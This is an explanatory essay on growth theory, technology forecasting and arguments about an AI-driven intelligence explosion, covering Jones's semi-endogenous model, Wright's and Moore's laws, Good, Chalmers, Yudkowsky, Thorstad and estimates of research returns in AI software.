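Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all came after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and some of these inventions also made research easier. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Computers are the hardest case to explain, because a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet income kept growing at about 2% a year.

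Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to weak links, tasks that hold back all the others. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If a job takes one hour of calculation and one hour of judgement, making the calculation 100 million times faster only doubles the number of jobs a person can finish in a day.

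Jones and Chris Tonetti estimate that around half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Automation moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But the tasks that people still do limit total output, so productivity growth can slow even as automation advances.

Another possible explanation is that growth would have slowed without the inventions, and the economy needed electricity, engines and computers just to keep growing at 2%. The straight line is consistent with this too, because nobody can observe an American economy that never had electricity. The two explanations have different implications for the future. If great inventions only prevent a slowdown, the next one may also only prevent one, and a few decades without a great invention would bring growth below 2%.

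The increase in research makes steady growth even harder to explain. In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, more researchers meant faster growth. The number of researchers had been rising for decades and kept rising, but growth did not speed up.

### More researchers, harder ideas

Economists call Jones's solution a semi-endogenous growth model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the same premise as Kremer's population model, that people can share an idea without using it up. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which grows according to

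growth rate of technology = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. β measures how fast percentage improvements get harder as technology advances.

If β is 0, a permanent increase in the number of researchers makes growth permanently faster. If β is above 0, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

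long-run growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

The model is called "semi-endogenous" because it explains technology by research but takes population growth, the ultimate source of researchers, as given. Growth stays steady in this model because research effort keeps growing as new ideas become harder to find. In the working-paper version of *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014), research effort grows by 4.2% a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61%, about 0.38 times as fast.

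That balance may be temporary. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better match between people's talents and their jobs, and a larger share of the world's people doing research. Like the fall in child mortality that sped up world population growth, these gains cannot continue forever. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the share doing research cannot exceed 100%. If only the contribution of population growth remained, economic growth would drop from 2% a year to about 0.4%.

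The model therefore explains steady growth in the past without implying that it will continue. It also doesn't seem to explain why a series of one-time gains added up to nearly the same rate for so long. Jones acknowledges that projecting 2% growth into the future has worked very well historically, but he argues that growth theory gives reasons to expect either slower or faster growth. Coefficient Giving found that most papers projecting world output to 2100 assume technology will advance at a preset rate, usually a constant one, without explaining why.

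### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. That pace continued for decades, but sustaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

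Across the American economy, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41. Broader measures of research that include other rich countries show a comparable or larger fall.

The table translates these findings into Jones's equation, with λ set to 1.

| | Computer chips | US economy |
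|---|---|---|
| Increase in research effort | 18-fold since the early 1970s | 23-fold since the 1930s |
| Rate of progress over that time | Steady, about 35% a year | Flat or falling |
| β | 0.2 | 3 |
| Researchers needed for the same growth rate after technology doubles | 1.15 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Doublings of technology each time cumulative research doubles | 5 | 1/3 |

Forecasters call the last row the returns to research, or r, and it differs greatly between the columns. Chips needed 18 times as many researchers mainly because their density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling needed 15% more researchers, which compounds to a 16-fold increase. The wider economy needed a similar increase in research effort for a far smaller improvement in technology.

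Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether ideas are getting harder to find at all, because the finding depends on measuring each idea as a percentage improvement. This is a good objection for chips. By Jones's estimate, each time density doubled, a researcher could add about 1.7 times as many transistors per year as before, so ideas got harder to find only in percentage terms. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. With β at 3, a doubling of technology cuts even the absolute gain per researcher to about a quarter of what it was.

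### Why harder ideas are compatible with both models

Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily slow technological progress, because the rate of progress also depends on how fast research effort grows. Chip density grew exponentially for decades even though each researcher contributed less and less to the percentage gain. If ideas keep growing 0.38 times as fast as effort, growth in effort of 1% a year would eventually give technological growth of about 0.4% a year, and growth in effort of 20% a year would give nearly 8%. If research effort grew faster and faster, so would technology.

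Coefficient Giving uses this theory to argue that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible this century. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and income growth will slow with it. But AI systems that could replace researchers would restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which ended when people began having smaller families. Growth could then accelerate.

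The findings of Bloom and colleagues therefore support the incremental model only if research effort won't grow much faster than it has. A hockey-stick forecast assumes that effort can outpace the rising difficulty. For AI, whether it can depends on the value of r in AI software.

### Forecasting a single technology

Moore's law now often refers to a more general pattern in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. In general,

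cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where a is the cost of the first unit and a 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a w of 0.32. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, Wright's law then implies that costs fall by about 8% every year, exactly as under Moore's law. The two laws diverge only when the growth of production changes. If it slows to 5% a year, costs fall by less than 2% under Wright's law, whereas Moore's law still implies 8%.

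Wright's law also allows a feedback loop, because cheaper products sell better and higher sales reduce costs further. But the loop makes production growth accelerate only if demand is very sensitive to price. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, each 1% cut in price would have to raise sales by more than about 3%.

Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several laws for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies. They forecast later costs using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for most of these technologies.

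Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, tried to work out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They applied Moore's law to 53 technologies and treated each cost as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost changes by the same amount every year on average, but random shocks push it up or down, and their effects last. In the simplest version,

typical error = K × √(h + h²/m)

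where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term inside the root reflects shocks that have yet to happen, and the second reflects mistakes in estimating the trend.

If yearly shocks are about 10%, a ten-year forecast based on twenty years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by about 1.9. With only five years of data, the typical error of the twenty-year forecast rises to a factor of 2.7. Real errors are larger, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors in their historical tests grew with the length of the forecast about as the theory implied.

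Simple extrapolation has also beaten more elaborate methods. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) compared thousands of projections from energy models with the actual cost of solar power from 2010 to 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about a fifth of their starting level. Forecasters who expected progress to slow were badly wrong, and would have done much better by assuming a steady exponential decline in costs.

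These tests favour technologies that succeeded, since people rarely keep decades of cost data on failures. They also concern costs, which don't necessarily predict a technology's effect on the economy. Still, they give the incremental model a record of many forecasts with measured errors, which few forecasts of long-run growth have.

### How often technologies jump

A trend can also break suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for inventions that seemed to have caused abrupt progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The researchers also collected suggestions from others, then chose measures for which they could find historical data, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

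They expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in only five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 88 |
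| More than 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 14 |

Only ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. Nuclear weapons, one of the clearest cases, increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, provided 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

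Such large numbers partly reflect how slowly things had improved before. Ships carrying messages across the Atlantic had become only slightly faster over centuries, so almost any faster method would have equaled many centuries of progress at the old rate. The size of a jump also depends on the measure used. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years relative to the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years relative to those still standing at the time. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective.

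The assumed curve can make just as much difference. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was growing hyperbolically. A forecaster who expects acceleration will therefore find fewer surprises in the same data.

About 32% of the trends had a jump that clearly broke from the past and equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. This is not the rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. If only twelve of a thousand technologies had such a jump and the search found all twelve, the survey could still report 32% when the true rate was 1.2%. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, although it may have missed some jumps in trends that it followed for only a short time. Katja Grace adds in AI Impacts'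 *Discontinuous progress in history* that another 48 events departed from the estimated trend by at least ten years, but that the earlier trends were too unclear for those departures to seem remarkable.

Some technologies also began to improve faster, which matters more for the hockey-stick model than a single jump does. After 1987, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. From 1956, the airspeed record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. But a sharp acceleration in one technology can turn out to be the steep part of an S-curve. The fast period in aviation was short, and the official record for a crewed jet has stood since 1976.

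None of these jumps produced a visible break in the growth of American income. Like industry in eighteenth-century Britain, most of these activities were too small a part of the economy to change the national total much. Even software accounts for only about 2% of American spending. Conversable Economist points out that making all of it free would raise output, but only up to a limit.

### One S-curve or an endless chain

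The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole won't level off, even if most individual technologies do, because new ones take over when old ones reach their limits. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his "Law of Accelerating Returns" as a succession of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that together form an exponential. Kurzweil traces this pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence that he expects in the mid-2040s.

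A chain of S-curves can form an exponential, but it doesn't have to. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If every technology takes twenty years to do this, performance grows by an average of about 12% a year while the chain continues. If the first takes twenty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, performance reaches infinity in forty years. But if every technology takes twenty years and the logarithm of the gain halves each time, so that gains shrink from tenfold to 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold, total performance never exceeds 100 times its starting level. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on the size and timing of future S-curves, which past ones do not determine.

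Extending the trend in one technology to everything else is even riskier. Fisher and Severini write that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, argues that technological progress as a whole follows a single S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of milestones in the history of life and humanity and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that change had already reached its maximum speed and would slow down. The milestones are weak evidence for either curve, because people who compile such lists may include too many recent events,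 which they remember better, and this would make history seem to speed up.

Modis also forecast that internet use would level off near 72%. That ceiling was far too low for rich countries, and more than 90% of American adults now go online. The ceiling of an S-curve is very difficult to estimate before growth has clearly slowed. Suppose three equally spaced surveys find internet use at 20%, 40% and 60% of the population. The S-curve through those points levels off at 80%. If the last survey had found 57% instead, the ceiling would be about 70%, and at 63% it would be about 94%.

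## Why a self-improving machine might grow faster than exponentially

Hockey-stick forecasts for AI assume that AI could design its own successor, whereas chips, aeroplanes and solar panels improved because people worked on them. Since the 1960s, supporters of this idea have argued that the resulting feedback loop would make progress accelerate. Whether they are right depends on how fast the research gets harder compared with how fast the machines get better at it.

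### Good's last invention

I. J. Good made the argument in two papers. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but that one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than science had ever made.

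The better-known version came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought someone would probably build it before 2000, whereas in 1962 he had guessed 1978.

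The dates were wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Its weakness is that it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. A machine that designs better than the people who designed it can presumably improve on itself, but if each improvement is smaller than the last, they can go on for ever and still add up to little. Good considered whether a ceiling on machine intelligence might prevent the explosion, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note he also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large.

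### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps so that critics could say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, which exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

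Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them, and Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles are lack of will and deliberate prevention.

He supports the first premise by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate. Even so, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

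The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at having children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Making a brain emulation more exact doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain either. But engineers can make a learning algorithm more intelligent by improving it or training it for longer.

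The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. For each system to design a significantly better one, a gain in intelligence must bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the series leads to superintelligence, and the forty-ninth generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting system. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the systems keep improving but never exceed the starting system's intelligence by more than about 21%, which falls short of superintelligence.

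Chalmers restricts the thesis to one class of systems and perhaps a hundred steps, because physical laws set limits anyway. Programming ability would be enough in place of general intelligence if good programmers could create better ones, though an explosion in programming would matter less if other abilities didn't improve with it.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, a hockey stick also requires each generation to take less time to build than the last. If every generation is 10% better but takes the same time to build, growth is only exponential. Chalmers adds a separate argument about speed, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings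 would fit into four years.

Yudkowsky later withdrew his support for this calculation, which assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Chips needed about 15% more researchers for each doubling. If that continued, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 4.7 years instead of four. Diminishing returns of this size would hardly delay the explosion. The calculation's more doubtful assumption is that research consists entirely of thinking, which a faster computer speeds up.

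### Running away or petering out

In 2008 Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute to work on such machines, made a more general argument, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes. He argued that when a system's output feeds back into its own improvement, the process should either peter out rapidly or run away, which he called going "FOOM". Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. Moore's law was exponential while people did the research, and he thought it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers took over that research.

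One can check this claim with the returns to research, r, the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and systems that are twice as good do twice as much of it in a month.

Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much new research as the doubling before. But the doubling before also made technology 2^r times better, so research now goes 2^r times as fast. The time a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

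2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows. In the general growth equation given earlier, B for technology is 1 − 1/r, which is positive only when r exceeds 1.

The table shows what happens when the first doubling of cumulative research takes six months.

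| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total, in months | Technology multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | 47 | 11 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 32 |
| 1.3 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 21 | 91 |

At r = 1.3, all the later doublings, however many there are, happen within about 32 months of the start. The formula must stop applying before then, but it still shows that a modest difference in r separates a process that is slowing down from one that grows beyond the formula's range in under three years.

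Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. But if r is between 0.9 and 1.1, the doubling time changes by no more than a factor of two over ten doublings of research, while technology improves between 500-fold and 2,000-fold. With noisy data, that could easily pass for steady growth, so the range of r that looks like steady growth is wider than he suggested.

A process with r below 1 doesn't have to peter out quickly either. There is a large range of ordinary incremental progress between runaway growth and a quick fizzle. At r = 0.5 technology improves by the same amount every year, and at r = 0.7 it improves by more each year than the year before, even though its percentage growth rate falls.

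Past research implies an r of about 5 for chips, which is above the threshold, and about 1/3 for the American economy, which is below it. People did most of the research in both cases, so neither value shows what would happen if AI did it. Answering that question requires an estimate of r for AI research itself.

### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, replied that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. On this view, a self-improving machine is one of very many contributors, and it gains more from using everyone's innovations than from working alone.

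A project that does 1% of the research in its field would have to become 99 times as productive to match everyone else combined. If its productivity doubles every six months, this takes about 40 months, long enough for competitors to copy, buy or reinvent much of what it has found. Under the r = 1.3 path in the table, it takes only about 21 months, so a stronger loop makes it easier for one project to pull ahead. But competitors could be running similar loops, and a project that keeps its discoveries secret may lose access to theirs.

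Hanson expects a new growth mode much faster than the industrial one, so he was not defending the incremental model. The dispute was over whether one system would leave the rest of the world behind or a whole economy of systems would speed up together. Everything Hanson said about innovation is compatible with a hockey stick in world output.

Christiano also expects rapid acceleration, but without a jump. He describes AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth already under way. He expects weaker AI to make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year, probably years before stronger AI makes it grow by 100% a year.

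*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why progress is usually this smooth. Most technologies combine many small innovations and still work, if less well, without some of them, so a slightly worse version tends to appear slightly earlier. Early guns, for example, were in some ways worse than crossbows, and they improved over centuries.

There are two kinds of exceptions to incremental progress. Powered flight arrived abruptly partly because few people were working on it, so a small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons did so because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until every part is in place. AI is too valuable for so few people to be working on it, so anyone who expects a sudden jump has to argue that AI resembles a chain reaction.

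Yudkowsky argued for such a threshold on the evidence that humans differ from chimpanzees far more in ability than in DNA. The reply is that evolution selected for intelligence only indirectly for most of that evolutionary history. Intelligence grew quickly once evolution briefly selected for it more directly, so the apparent jump may reflect a change in what evolution selected for rather than a threshold in intelligence.

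Growth need not jump when r passes 1, even though that threshold resembles the one for a chain reaction. If r rises gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, each doubling at first takes longer than the last, by a shrinking margin, and then begins to take slightly less time. A jump requires something else to change abruptly, such as AI taking over most of the research at once.

Christiano's test for a smooth takeoff, that world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, can detect such a change. If output keeps pace with technology, and the loop is already running while output takes more than four years to double, every value of r passes the test, because B never reaches 1 in this model and even the steeper hyperbola with B = 1 passes. But an economy that goes straight from growing 3% a year to doubling in six months fails, because it skips the four-year doubling. The result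 therefore depends on how gradually the loop starts.

### Whether diminishing returns stop the loop

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it requires. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, each billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

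But the machines' research effort also compounds. r already includes the growing difficulty, and growth accelerates if effort rises faster than difficulty. Thorstad's examples make it likely that r is finite and in some fields low, but they do not show that it is below 1 for AI.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing had somewhat more design ability than an average person, and that this made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. As Thorstad objects, this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many people who were more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

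These objections leave the thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false. That is enough for Thorstad's argument, because he considers the growth claims extraordinary and thinks they need extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary they seem depends on how one reads the past. More acceleration is a strange prediction to someone who starts with American incomes since 1870, but not to someone who sees 10,000 years of world output as one long acceleration.

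His point about relying on a short stretch of evidence also applies to r, because a value above 1 today might not last. Suppose r is 1.3 for the first five doublings in the example and 0.7 afterwards. The doublings shorten from 6 months to 2.6, then lengthen back to 6 months by the tenth. The ten doublings improve technology about a thousandfold in about 41 months, compared with 60 months at a constant r of 1. So a loop that soon weakens could still produce a hockey stick, followed by the top of an S-curve. Chalmers's argument likewise requires only enough steps to reach superintelligence.

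Thorstad also examines the version in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

Difficulty is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. In his example, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18 months. To support the assumption, he cites Moore's law and supposes that computing capacity kept doubling while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant.

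Thorstad points out that the effort behind chips rose eighteenfold. He concludes that the difficulty rose too, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth. But he confuses percentage gains with absolute gains. As chips got denser, each researcher added more and more transistors a year, so the difficulty of adding one more fell, much as Bostrom's model requires.

Thorstad has a stronger case when he argues that more transistors don't bring a proportional increase in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and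 oil reservoir modelling.

Part of that result comes from the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This doesn't explain the weather forecasts, but it shows that we can't say how fast ability grows until we choose a unit. Chalmers likewise concedes that his own argument can hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic one.

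Using r requires no scale of intelligence, because only how much research a system does matters. Thorstad's evidence still counts against this version of the loop. If systems with twice the computing power did only slightly more research, better chips would add little to the effort that produces the next improvement.

### Intelligence as one input among many

Good compared his machine with any single person, but designing a modern computer takes thousands of people, using instruments, factories, power stations and earlier computers. A machine could outperform each of these people and still fall far short of all of them working together with their equipment.

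A broader objection is that individual intelligence is only one bottleneck among many. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had far fewer tools and less shared knowledge, which have long helped to produce the next generation of tools. In that sense civilisation is already a self-improving system, and AI would improve only some of its parts. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth has slowed since the 1960s. Some parts also have little room to improve. Many electric motors and pumps already run at around 90% efficiency.

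The objection has a simple form in the model. Suppose that doubling technology multiplies research effort by 2^φ instead of 2, because other inputs don't keep up. Growth then accelerates only if

φ × r > 1

If φ is 0.5, each doubling of the technology level raises research effort by only 41%, so r must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. Growth therefore slows when r is 1.3, although the same value causes an explosion when research depends on AI alone.

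A strict bottleneck, like the weak links Jones describes, is worse because it eventually pushes φ towards zero. Thorstad applies the same idea to algorithms, following the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous, the algorithm as a whole runs only ten times faster.

One reply is that AI systems can be copied. Many copies together could match thousands of engineers, so no single machine has to be more capable than all of them. The copies could also design and run factories and power stations, so the other inputs might grow too. For example, factories could make more motors even if motors can't be made more efficient. But the copies need chips and electricity, and factories take time to build, so how fast this wider feedback loop could run depends on construction as well as intelligence.

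Automating 90% of a job can make it at most ten times faster, while automating 99% can make it up to a hundred times faster, so most of the gain comes when the last human tasks disappear. This could explain why growth has not sped up even though computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades: people were still the bottleneck. But the remaining limits could instead be physical, and then replacing the people would change much less.

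The two explanations differ most for work that depends on slow physical processes. Faster thinking doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, and a chip factory takes time to build no matter who designed it. Software research has fewer such delays, because a program can write, run and test another program on computers that already exist. If a self-improving loop can accelerate anywhere, it is most likely to do so in software research, at least until its experiments need more computing power than those computers can supply.

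## Models of automated AI research

Most models of self-improving AI start with software, where self-improvement faces the fewest physical delays. In these models, AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and on how much a shortage of chips would hold the research back. Researchers have tried to estimate both, mostly from about a decade of data.

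### Estimating r for AI software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis finds that the cost of running a language model of fixed quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for software efficiency.

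Dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software gives a rough value of r. If effort doubles every nine months and software every six, r is 1.5. Epoch used a more careful statistical version of this method for several fields, and Eth and Davidson added a very rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
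| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give image recognition the most weight because it uses the same kind of neural network as today's leading systems. They then raise the estimate, perhaps twofold, for improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompts, which the training figures miss, and again, perhaps twofold, for new abilities that don't appear as efficiency gains. This gives an r of roughly 1 to 4, which falls to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed number of chips. In a footnote, they put the probability of a software explosion under these conditions at between 30% and 60%, assuming that people don't prevent it.

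That probability depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements. The image recognition figure is only 40% above the threshold of 1, and each adjustment could change r by a factor of about two. The figure may also be too high, because Epoch measured research effort by counting published researchers. Their computers were getting faster too, so this method credits researchers with some progress that came from hardware. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each increase in computing power may have made new easy discoveries possible, and that these would run out if hardware stayed fixed.

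Later estimates are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but it warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

### How fast the loop could run

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation first cuts the doubling time to one month. With an r of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in ten months. They think this is roughly comparable to the present yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula gives an infinite software level in under three months.

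So even a loop that is slowing down could produce a year of very fast progress if it starts fast enough. Its starting speed depends on how much work the first automated researchers could do. The computers that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions. But if a copy needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

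Training could also slow the loop, since each new generation of a leading system has taken months to train. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But shorter runs use up some of the gains in efficiency. A laboratory that becomes 30 times as efficient might train its next model in a third of the time, leaving only a tenfold gain for making it more capable. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, though they allow that laboratories may be unable to keep shortening their runs while keeping r above 1.

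### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If automation multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is 0, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

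If researchers and computing power matter equally at the start and only the number of researchers grows, effective research increases by the factors shown in the table.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

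Below 1 there is always a ceiling, however many researchers a laboratory adds. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the feedback loop. In the notation of Jones's growth equation, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their conditions for an explosion are then:

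- If σ is above 1, λ ÷ β must exceed 1. This is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ ÷ β must exceed 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. With equal weights, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to set off an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 therefore makes an endless software explosion very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. With a σ of 0.9, research effort in the example could rise 512-fold before reaching its ceiling.

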